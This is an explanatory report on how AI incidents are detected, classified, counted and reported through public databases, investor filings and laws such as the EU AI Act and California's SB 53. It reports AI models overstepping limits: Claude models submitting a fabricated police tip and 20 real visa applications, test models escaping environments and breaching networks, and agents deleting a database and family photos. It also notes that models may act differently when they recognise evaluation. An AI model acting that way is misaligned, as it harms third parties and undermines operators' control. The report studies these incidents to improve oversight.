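# Incident data systems for detecting and attributing harms from AI

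## What an incident data system does

An incident data system collects reports and records of things that went wrong, looks for patterns in them, works out causes and passes the findings to people who can act on them. Aviation, medicine, road safety and nuclear power have had such systems for decades. The equivalents for artificial intelligence (AI) are newer and more scattered. They include public databases that editors build largely from news stories, reports that some laws now require from companies, and developers' logs of their own models' behaviour.

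A minor case from 2026 includes most of the elements an incident data system handles. On 18 July, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran an automated test that had Claude Haiku 4.5 "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One of the pages was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia Police Department collects tips about open homicide cases. The model filled in the tip form as if it were a witness and wrote that it recalled someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page had given no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the company said the instructions "did not rule out form submissions" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026).

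The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and had gone no further. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that the company notified the department on 7 October.

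The event, its detection and its notification have three different dates, which Hoefer (2026) treats separately in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The two delays between them need different remedies. Nobody at Anthropic spotted the entry in the logs for 72 days, a delay that better monitoring would have shortened. The company then took another nine days to tell the police, and only a quicker decision would have shortened that. The department called the delay "unacceptable". A legal deadline running from detection would have affected only the nine days.

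### From event to correction

The process from incident to correction has seven steps: event, detection, report, classification, signal, investigation and correction. Information is lost at every step.

An incident data system can detect an event only if the event leaves traces. The false tip left a police record and a log entry at Anthropic, but only the log entry showed that a machine had written the tip. Evidence of harm from AI is typically split in this way. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that no single actor can see all the indicators of harm. Other events leave nothing that anyone keeps. If a person follows a chatbot's bad advice, is harmed and tells nobody, the harm never enters the system.

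Detection means finding an incident from the traces it leaves, and incidents outside the search stay unknown. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic conceded that its monitoring had neglected evaluations, and that it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of the evaluation transcripts. Much larger searches can also miss incidents. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet and found three incidents, Fortune (2026) reported. The review had missed a separate batch of transcripts. According to SecurityWeek, that batch contained a fourth break-in, from January, which Anthropic discovered only after it found the missing files in August. Automated monitors also miss some incidents in ordinary commercial use. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people,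 rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

In a report, whoever detected an incident tells others what happened, when, which system was involved and who was harmed. Some details are left out for good reasons. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) withheld the names of the affected organisations, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It also judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", which outsiders can hardly check without knowing whom to ask. (Philadelphia is an exception because its police issued their own statement.) A less respectable reason for leaving things out is to avoid legal exposure. Hoefer observes that a candid report may set out what failed and what the engineers knew at the time, which would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher.

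Even the dates in a report can be ambiguous. The European Commission's template has fields for the start, end and detection of an incident, but Sidhu and colleagues note that it does not define "end date". The Philadelphia incident could have ended on 18 July, when the model submitted the form, or in October, when the police found the false record.

Classification groups reports under headings so that an analyst can find similar ones together, and the choice of headings determines which reports are grouped. Anthropic sorted its cases by behaviour, and one of its categories was submitting a sensitive form on a real website when Claude should not have. The tip, a false witness statement, belongs in that category, and so does a second case from the same disclosure. In that case, a Claude model had to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the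 model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted that instead. Hoefer recounts that it filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way, none of which the department processed. A database sorted by type of harm might well put the false witness statement and the visa applications far apart, and nobody would then see the resemblance.

Similar cases, once grouped together, may amount to a signal, which is a pattern in the data that suggests a possible link between a system and a harm and justifies investigation. Anthropic saw such a pattern and described most of the behaviours in its report as "persistence", the tendency of a model that cannot complete a task to work around a restriction instead of stopping. The label fits the visa forms well but the tip less well, because the instructions in that case had not barred form submissions. If the two are grouped under one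 signal, investigators could look for one cause where there are two. More often, signals are missed because weak patterns disappear among thousands of alerts that staff have to sift by hand, and because nobody adds up harms that look trivial individually.

Investigators use the signal and the surviving evidence to try to establish causes. They need the technical record (what the user or tester asked, what the model did, what permissions it had) and the organisational record, such as who approved the set-up and what safeguards that person believed were in place. They cannot recover records that nobody preserved. This is why three US agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published voluntary practices in October 2026 for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI agents. According to Hoefer's summary, the agencies ask developers to keep tamper-resistant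 logs, reconstruct what the agents did, look for root causes and strengthen controls before a system resumes operation.

The purpose of detecting incidents is to correct what caused them. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic turned off live web access for its internal evaluations and is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Fixes like these protect people only from the company that makes them, unless other companies learn of the findings. For example, Anthropic began the July review that detected this behaviour because OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform.

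### Incident, hazard and near miss

Most policy bodies define an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led to harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, gives the example of an innocent person arrested because of a facial recognition system. A hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. A test that sends a model to live websites, with instructions that leave it free to submit forms, is a hazard even before the model does anything. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The Philadelphia tip is probably best classified as a near miss, because it could have wasted detectives' time or thrown suspicion on a bystander but went no further than spam. One can also argue that it was an incident, because a false statement sat in a police department's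 homicide records for 81 days and that is harm enough.

The two most influential definitions would settle that argument differently. The AI Incident Database counts "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system "is implicated". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose wording other bodies have borrowed, counts an event, a circumstance or a series of events in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads to harm, directly or indirectly. It lists four kinds:

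- injury to people or damage to their health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The database includes near misses and the OECD definition does not, so the tip qualifies for the database on either reading but meets the OECD definition only if someone can show actual harm. The database also requires much less proof: an allegation is enough, and the AI system need only be implicated. The OECD definition counts an event only once somebody has decided that the system led to the harm. A third collection, the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), includes events that potentially cause harm, but only once they become public, so the tip did not count as an incident there until October.

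The American guidance of October 2026 defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromises the controls its operator had set. Harm is not a criterion, so an incident counts even if nobody outside the developer is affected. The guidance also has a separate category for control near misses. Hoefer thinks the visa applications fit the main definition well, because the model left the practice environment it had been given. The tip is harder to classify, because Anthropic had forbidden destructive submissions and people could disagree about whether an invented witness statement is "destructive".

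Definitions also differ on whether events during testing count. The AI Incident Database's stated purpose is to record failures of systems deployed in the real world. Read strictly, that excludes both of Anthropic's cases, though the editors encourage contributors to submit an event when in doubt. The OECD's definition covers development as well as use, so it includes tests. California's law on frontier AI models, SB 53, excludes deception that an evaluation was designed to elicit from a model. The sensible dividing line seems to be whether the test reached anyone outside it. For Philadelphia's police, who received a false tip in a live system, it made no difference that the sender was being evaluated.

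### One incident or many

The number of incidents recorded depends on what counts as one incident. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one false visa application to May and nineteen to August. That makes twenty incidents if each application counts as one, two if each month's activity does, and one if the underlying fault does. The break-ins that Anthropic found in its test transcripts raise the same difficulty. The company counted four, but one spanned four separate runs, and all came from a single partner's test environments. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* accordingly called the matter "a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures".

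When a system is widely used, the numbers can differ much more. Suppose an update causes a chatbot to give the wrong dose for a common medicine, and a thousand people take that dose. That is one fault, a thousand injuries, and perhaps one newspaper story. The OECD's phrase "series of events" would allow a single entry for all of it. The AI Incident Database records reports separately from incidents, so ten articles about one event don't count as ten events, but this doesn't settle how many events there were. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count incidents as an open problem, both for a failure that recurs and for harm that one model spreads across many people or separate deployments.

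There may be no single right way to count incidents, because people count for different purposes. An engineer wants the number of faults, since each needs one repair. A health authority wants the number of people hurt. Anyone calculating a rate needs a count of events that matches the exposure, which is the amount of use in which the harm could have occurred. A record can serve all these purposes if it keeps the fault, the separate events and the people affected as three distinct entries, but not if it keeps only a total. Totals from databases that count differently also can't be compared.

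### Detecting, counting, explaining and assigning responsibility

Evidence that is enough to detect a harm may be useless for counting how often it has happened. One log entry was enough to detect the Philadelphia tip. To say how many such submissions Claude models have made, Anthropic would need a search with known coverage. Its report includes only the cases it has "identified to date", so its figures are a minimum.

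Explaining the tip takes another kind of evidence, because an explanation depends on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if one factor had been different. An investigator would need to know, for example, whether the model would have submitted the form if the instructions had forbidden it, or invented a witness if the test had used copies of websites instead of live ones. Several factors contributed to the tip, including the gap in the instructions, the open web access and the model's tendency to make up a memory. Removing any one of them might have prevented the tip, so it is often a mistake to look for a single cause of an incident.

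Explaining why an incident happened does not settle who is legally responsible for it. A court considers what duty a company owed, to whom, and whether it should have foreseen the result, so two firms could contribute equally to an accident and only one be liable. In some areas of law, a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product whether or not it was careless. A system built to assign blame also tends to collect less information about causes, because people describe their mistakes more freely when their accounts will not end up in a lawsuit.

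Developers test their models before release, but those tests are designed to find failures that somebody thought of. Deployment brings new kinds of attack, unplanned uses and behaviour that emerges only in real use. Tests are also a poor guide to how often failures occur. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic advises caution about the rates in its own audits because the search deliberately targeted interesting failures. It adds that a model may behave differently when it recognises an evaluation. How often a harm affects real users depends on who they are and what they ask for, which a developer cannot learn until they start using the system.

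## Databases built from news and public submissions

Outsiders learn about failures of deployed AI systems mainly from news stories, court papers and public notices. Three open databases collect these accounts. People edit the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, while the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to find and sort news stories. None of them can record an event until somebody has published something about it.

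### One crash, from notice to incident number

On 9 November 2026, the Japanese city of Toyooka began a passenger trial of a self-driving bus. That morning the bus detected a large oncoming vehicle, swerved left to avoid it and hit a stone wall. No one was hurt. The city suspended the service and posted a notice that gave the cause as unknown. Five days later, the AI Incident Database listed the notice as a source for Incident 1825.

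Anyone may submit a source to the database. The submitter enters the source's address, title, author, publication date and full text, and marks it as evidence of either an incident or an "issue", the database's word for a hazard. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to add later documents about the same event to the existing incident. A newspaper report on the crash, or a city announcement of its cause in the new year, would therefore go under incident 1825.

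Before opening an incident, an editor must identify a specific event, find harm or near harm, and check that the database does not already have it. The editor also applies a "but-for" test, judging whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The Toyooka crash seems to pass because, according to the notice, the bus detected the vehicle and swerved. But an operator and a safety officer were on board, and the crash might not pass if the investigators find that one of them had taken the controls.

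There is also little evidence of harm. The city did not mention any damage, although a bus hitting a stone wall would almost certainly cause some. If there was none, the crash might not qualify as near harm, because the guide limits that term to cases in which something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, the term covers a dangerous robot that a worker switches off in time, but usually not one that detects its own fault and shuts down.

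Finally, the editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, and names the developer, the deployer, the system and whoever was harmed. Most titles in the database contain "reportedly" or "allegedly". The title of incident 1825 has neither, presumably because the city had announced the collision itself. It also gives the bus's maker and model (Autonomous a2z's ROii), which the city's notice does not include. The editors do not investigate, and Atherton and McGregor write that the database "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim".

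### Collecting the news automatically

The OECD's monitor starts from Event Registry, a platform that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the next steps. A small language model discards groups that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the group takes the most common label, so a group first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe a hazard. Another model writes the title and summary and fills in details such as the type of harm. It also compares the new entry with the ten most similar existing ones to check whether any covers the same event.

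The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. If Toyooka announces in January what caused the crash, the monitor would probably treat the coverage as a new event, whereas an editor at the AI Incident Database would add it to incident 1825. The monitor would have missed the crash if no outlet that Event Registry follows had reported it, because a notice on a city's website is not a news article.

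AIAAIC has a wider scope. Its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, invites submissions about controversies as well as incidents, including those involving automation that may not be AI. A public dispute over how Toyooka chose its bus might qualify even if the bus had not touched a wall. The editors are particularly interested in demonstrable harm and in cases where real or perceived secrecy about a system contributed to a backlash.

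### Classifying the crash in three ways

Finding patterns across incidents requires a taxonomy, a fixed set of categories for describing them. Outside groups have contributed several taxonomies to the AI Incident Database, each designed to help answer a different question.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University, focuses on what harm occurred. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* lists the four elements that CSET requires: someone or something that suffered, a harm event or potential harm, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. CSET separates tangible harm (observable injury, loss or damage) from intangible harm, such as bias against a protected group. The Toyooka crash would be tangible harm to property if it damaged the wall or the bus. CSET would probably assign it the middle of three autonomy levels,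 at which a system acts by itself while a person watches and can override it.

CSET's definition is stricter than the database's. Only 59 of the 82 incidents that CSET's annotators placed in the information and communication sector met CSET's definition. CSET will not classify the bus incident because it stopped annotating in June 2024, after nearly 300 incidents.

The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy (GMF) deals with technical causes. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, explain that annotators record what the system was for, how it worked and what went wrong, and mark each answer as "known" or "potential". The goal of the Toyooka bus, driving passengers autonomously, is known. The software may have misjudged the gap to the wall or miscalculated the bus's position, so these are potential failures. Once the city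 publishes its findings, an annotator could change one of them to known.

GMF works well for a crash but badly for a deepfake scam, in which the AI does exactly what its user wants. When Paeth and colleagues wrote their paper, annotators had applied GMF to 188 of more than 750 incidents.

The causal taxonomy of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) records whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether the harm was intended, and whether it happened before or after deployment. On the facts so far, the bus crash would be classified as caused by AI, unintentional and after deployment, although the last label is debatable because the service was a trial. These labels explain very little about why a harm happened. A chatbot that invents a court case would get the same three labels as the bus crash, and an engineer could not use them to fix either system.

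### How far the classifications agree

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to apply this taxonomy and four others to entries from the AI Incident Database. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) had already described this approach. The model rates the severity of ten types of harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test of this approach in which eight language models classified ten incidents. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified the same incidents using the same instructions, then settled their differences. MIT compared the models' answers with the ones the reviewers had agreed on.

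The reviewers often disagreed before they talked. MIT measured their agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was only 0.31 on severity, and 0.56 on the level of risk under the EU's AI Act. CSET's annotators also varied. According to Paeth and colleagues, clearer definitions and examples reduced that variation but did not remove it.

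MIT concluded that the models are comparable in accuracy to the human reviewers. Several models did match the reviewers on severity, but the reviewers' score was only 0.31, so a model could match it and still be wrong much of the time. On the EU risk level, four of the eight models agreed with the reviewers less than chance would predict. MIT then rewrote the instructions, after which the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached the human level on all five taxonomies. But MIT had developed the new instructions on the same ten incidents, so the improvement may not carry over to others. MIT plans to test the instructions on a separate set. With only ten incidents, one changed answer also moves the exact-match score by ten percentage points for three of the taxonomies. If the tracker shows that severe incidents have doubled, it is worth reading the entries before relying on that result.

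### Duplicates, composites and doubtful cases

Automatic grouping can split one event into two incidents or merge separate events into one. In early October 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed the same manipulated video of the Indian actress Janhvi Kapoor as two incidents, dated a day apart. A data leak at Hyundai Capital, a South Korean lender, had its own entry and also appeared in another about attacks on several banks.

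The opposite error occurred in an entry of 1 December, "AI-Driven Cyberattacks Breach Government and Simulated Networks in UK and Canada". It combines a British test, in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated company network, with a real breach of Canadian government networks. The OECD also lists the Canadian breach separately, so it counts that breach twice. It also counts the simulated breach as harm that has occurred.

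In other entries, it is doubtful that AI was involved or made a difference. The monitor classified a wave of attacks on South Korean financial firms as an AI incident under a title describing them as "AI-driven", but the explanation beneath mentions only "the possibility that AI was used". Another entry concerns South Korean parole records whose masking people could remove with AI tools or simply by copying and pasting the text. This incident would probably fail the AI Incident Database's but-for test, because the ministry had exposed the names whether or not anyone used AI.

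The AI Incident Database also accepts cases where AI involvement is doubtful, but its editors put the doubt in the title. Incident 1552 is a fatal crash into a Texas home, and the evidence of AI involvement is that the driver of the Tesla reportedly said a driver-assistance mode was on. Incident 1492 is about a "purportedly AI-enabled" targeting system and a strike on an Iranian primary school. People who read the entries can see these qualifications, but a count of incidents leaves them out.

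The databases also overlap because they draw on similar public reports, so adding up their totals would count some events twice. It is hard to tell how much they overlap because AI incidents have no common numbering. Cybersecurity has a shared catalogue that gives each known software vulnerability a number, which lets two organisations check whether they mean the same one. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) attributes the difficulty of combining the AI collections to differences in their structure and detail. MIT's tracker cannot be used to confirm a trend in the AI Incident Database, since it takes its incidents from there.

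### What a rising count can mean

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, reports 362 incidents for 2025. The AI Incident Database has since grown faster. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025) covers 101 new incident numbers for August to October 2025. The next edition covers 108, followed by 109 for February to April 2026 and 148 for May to July. By mid-November, incident numbers had reached 1828, about 210 higher than at the end of July.

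The OECD's totals are far larger. Its monitor held about 18,100 entries on 6 October and 19,533 on 2 December, an increase of about 25 a day. But these entries include hazards, a label the OECD's models apply broadly. Recent examples are a former OpenAI researcher's warning that advanced AI could reduce asset values by up to $500 trillion, and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre into orbit.

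A count can rise because AI is doing more harm, but also because more people use it, journalists write about it more or editors search harder. Editors' searches explain part of the latest rise. After reading about manipulated election videos in Kosovo, Atherton searched the local press for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 new entries come from Kosovo, equal to more than a third of the increase over the previous quarter. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest from 2021 and a failed earthquake warning from 2023, so the total for any year can keep growing long after it ends.

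The OECD also reports incidents and hazards as a share of all AI news, to adjust for growth in coverage. *AI incidents analysis and trends*, a talk on the OECD's monitor, reported that the share had stayed stable while the number rose, and the monitor's homepage now reports a fall in the share. However, a run of product launches would lower the share by adding to AI news, even if harms did not decrease. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* has the same limitation because it tracks press coverage of 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks. Measuring whether AI is becoming more dangerous would require dividing the number of harms by exposure to AI, and news archives do not contain exposure data.

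New entries can still reveal a kind of failure that was rare or unknown before. In the months up to April 2026, Atherton noticed a cluster of cases in which AI agents destroyed data while doing ordinary work. One agent deleted a company's production database during a task in a test environment, and another deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs. A few such cases are enough to warn other users, whatever the true rate is.

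### What companies tell their investors

Companies may know about an incident before any journalist does, so their own disclosures could fill gaps in the news. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, checked whether filings with the US securities regulator do this. They matched 307 of the 1,389 incidents in the AI Incident Database dated 2019 to 2026 to 21 companies listed in the United States. They then searched the annual, quarterly and current reports each company filed in the 12 months after the incident.

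Only four of the 307 incidents (1.3%) were identifiable in the filings. For three more, the company reported a legal consequence without properly describing the event. In 278 cases, the company discussed the same type of technology or harm only in general terms, and in the other 22 the search found nothing related. The general language matched both the technology and the harm in only 84 cases. The incidents disclosed to investors had usually cost a lot of money or led to formal legal proceedings. Zillow, for example, reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its Cruise robotaxis.

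These figures do not show that companies broke the law, because companies generally have to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important. Chincholikar and Chawla rated 215 of the 307 incidents as limited in severity. Still, companies disclosed only two of the 42 severe incidents, even counting disclosures of legal consequences. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the incidents, but 92.5% of the remaining incidents were undisclosed even without the five companies that had the most. The search seems to have missed little, since Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings for 40 of the undisclosed incidents and found no mention of them.

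The study covers only incidents that had already become public. It cannot show how many others companies know about and have never disclosed anywhere.

### The case for an uneven record

A database built from published accounts over-represents newsworthy events and those covered by the English-language press. The editors have tried to correct the language bias by searching the Balkan media and asking for submissions in other languages, but this has created a new imbalance, so Kosovo now appears to have more AI incidents than many far larger countries.

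Slow and widespread harms are even harder to record, because an editor needs to know what happened, to whom and when. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm came into use or when the harm ended, and an editor could count one incident or one for every family. In another of their examples, YouTube allegedly recommended videos about election fraud most often to people who already doubted the result, which may have harmed society without clearly harming any one viewer.

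The editors acknowledge these limits but still argue for keeping the record. Paeth and colleagues point out that some facts are unavailable to outsiders and others are lost to everyone, for example because the logs no longer exist. Even a law requiring companies to report would leave gaps, and similar uncertainty has not stopped incident reporting in aviation or cybersecurity. Atherton describes the work as "giving scattered reports a fixed place in the record". This is a good argument for a collection meant to show what can go wrong, where one well-documented case may be enough, but a much weaker one for using the collection as a source of statistics.

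The best argument for the database may be that it is open. Anyone can download a copy, which let two independent researchers compare it with company filings. Its editors also publish their rules and warn readers about clusters created by their own searches, so outsiders can find faults in the record and allow for some of them.

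## Reports that the law requires

News-based databases can record only published incidents, and companies leave most AI incidents out of their filings to investors. Some governments now require companies to report incidents to an authority. Every such rule needs a trigger that defines which events a company must report. Events that don't meet the trigger stay private unless the company chooses to disclose them, so most of the debate about these laws is over where to set it.

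Most laws written for AI are too new to judge by their results. The longest-running mandatory reporting system for AI in everyday use is a US order on crashes of automated vehicles, which has produced data since 2021.

### Five years of crash reports

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, ordered more than 100 manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. Its standing general order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving, and driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and control speed while a person supervises. A crash counts if the system was in use during the 30 seconds before impact. Without that window, a company could leave out a crash in which the software handed control back to the driver just before impact.

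The crash must also be serious. Under the original order, a crash was serious if it involved a death, a hospital visit, a deployed air bag, a vehicle towed away, or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies had to report such a crash within one day of learning of it and send an update on the tenth day. An amendment in force since June 2025 extended the deadline to five days and ended the reporting of driver-assistance crashes that were serious only because a vehicle was towed. Operators of fully automated vehicles also report less serious crashes in monthly batches, but now only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000.

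On the form, companies report the vehicle, place, time, road, weather, speed, object struck, damage and worst injury. They also report how they found out about the crash, for example from the car's own data link, a customer's complaint or the press. NHTSA publishes the answers as downloadable tables, but companies may claim confidentiality for three fields: the software version, whether the system was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. An outsider looking for causes would want all three. Tesla withheld them all for years, while Waymo let NHTSA publish its written accounts.

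The reports have led to investigations. In October 2024, NHTSA opened one into Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software after finding four reports of crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one that killed a pedestrian. Although there were only four reports, they all involved poor visibility, which pointed to a specific weakness in how the cars detect their surroundings.

Even when the law requires a report, the company writes it and can leave out important facts. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit the pedestrian, stopped, and then pulled over, dragging the person about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Video from the vehicle showed what had happened, but an omission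 would be much harder to catch in a crash with no video.

Companies also differ in how many of their own crashes they find. NHTSA's first release, in June 2022, listed 392 driver-assistance crashes over about ten months, including 273 involving Teslas and 90 involving Hondas. Teslas send crash data to the manufacturer automatically, whereas Honda said that its reports were based on unverified statements from customers. Some of the difference therefore reflects Tesla's better detection, and a fair comparison would also need the miles driven, which the order does not collect. Tesla still misses many crashes. When NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, it noted that Tesla mostly received data on crashes in which an air bag or similar device had deployed, and that air bags deploy in only about 18% of crashes reported to the police. In August 2025, the agency began examining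 why Tesla had filed some reports months late.

A new reporting requirement can also create an apparent trend. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) describes a significant rise in crashes linked to Autopilot between 2019 and 2023, to more than 736. The order took effect halfway through that period, so requiring companies to report probably accounts for some of the rise.

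### The EU's two duties

The European Union's AI Act imposes two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or controls a safety function in a regulated product. A provider is whoever markets a system under its own name, usually the developer. Article 55 applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk". A general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, so if one contributes to a user's death, any report the Act requires would usually fall under Article 55.

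Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents. The amended text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider has two days to report a disruption of infrastructure or an infringement that spreads across several countries, ten days to report a death, and 15 days to report any other serious incident. The time runs from when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. The provider may submit an incomplete first report if the full one follows.

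Reports go to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened, which must act within seven days and tell the European Commission. Since the 2026 amendment, a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model generally reports to the Commission's AI Office instead. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes this change as part of a wider centralisation of enforcement. The provider must also investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could spoil a later search for causes. Neither article requires anyone to publish the reports.

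The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) tries to narrow the word "indirectly", which could be read very broadly. The draft adopts a but-for test much like the AI Incident Database's. If an AI tool misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment, the tool is an indirect cause. Harm that results from wrong and unexpected use does not count. For fundamental rights, the draft would require reports only of large-scale interference, such as a recruitment system that excludes applicants by ethnicity, and not of a single wrongly rejected applicant.

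When an AI tool is itself a medical device, Article 73 of the AI Act limits reports to infringements of fundamental rights, because separate device rules already cover injuries. An authority that read only these reports would therefore see few of the injuries that medical AI causes.

It is also doubtful whether anyone has to report under Article 73 yet. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the European Union's amending regulation did not change it. The regulation postponed only the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so formally it applies now, but the rule that decides which systems are high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. The most natural reading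 is that the reporting duty is in force but does not yet legally cover any system, although a court might disagree.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay. It has applied since August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies may choose to sign, gives the details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signing makes it easier to show compliance, but companies that don't sign must still comply with Article 55.

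The code sets four reporting deadlines, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* also lists. Three match Article 73: two days for disruption to infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The fourth is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a report must give the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the corrective action and a root cause analysis. The developer then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Signatories must also watch the press and public incident databases for harms involving their models, so a volunteer's entry in the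 AI Incident Database could start the legal process.

### California, New York and China

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which in practice means a small number of large companies. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Sidhu and colleagues quote the four events that qualify:

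- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The first three require that the damage has already happened, so only the fourth can give early warning. The law calls an incident "catastrophic" only if that single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

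The report need only give the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. It does not have to give a root cause. California exempts the reports from its public records law, but from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary with the details anonymised and combined. Because the law covers so few developers and sets such a high threshold for reporting, the summary may draw on very few reports.

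New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. An earlier version tied reportable incidents to "critical harm", meaning at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage. Sidhu and colleagues note that the final text uses California's definition instead. The reporting deadline is 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which is much shorter than California's. A new state office will receive the reports and publish annual findings. An incident covered by both laws would thus have to be reported separately to each state, by different deadlines.

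China's 2023 measures on generative AI require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. The duty depends on whether the content is illegal, not on whether it hurt anyone, so a chatbot's bad medical advice might not trigger it. Chinese companies must also report all serious cybersecurity incidents, whether or not they involve AI, usually within four hours under rules in force since November 2025.

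Reporting requirements are more limited elsewhere. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents and to submit the results to the government. Dixon and Frase also listed Canada among the countries that had enacted or proposed mandatory reporting, but the Canadian bill lapsed in January 2025.

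### The Hugging Face breach

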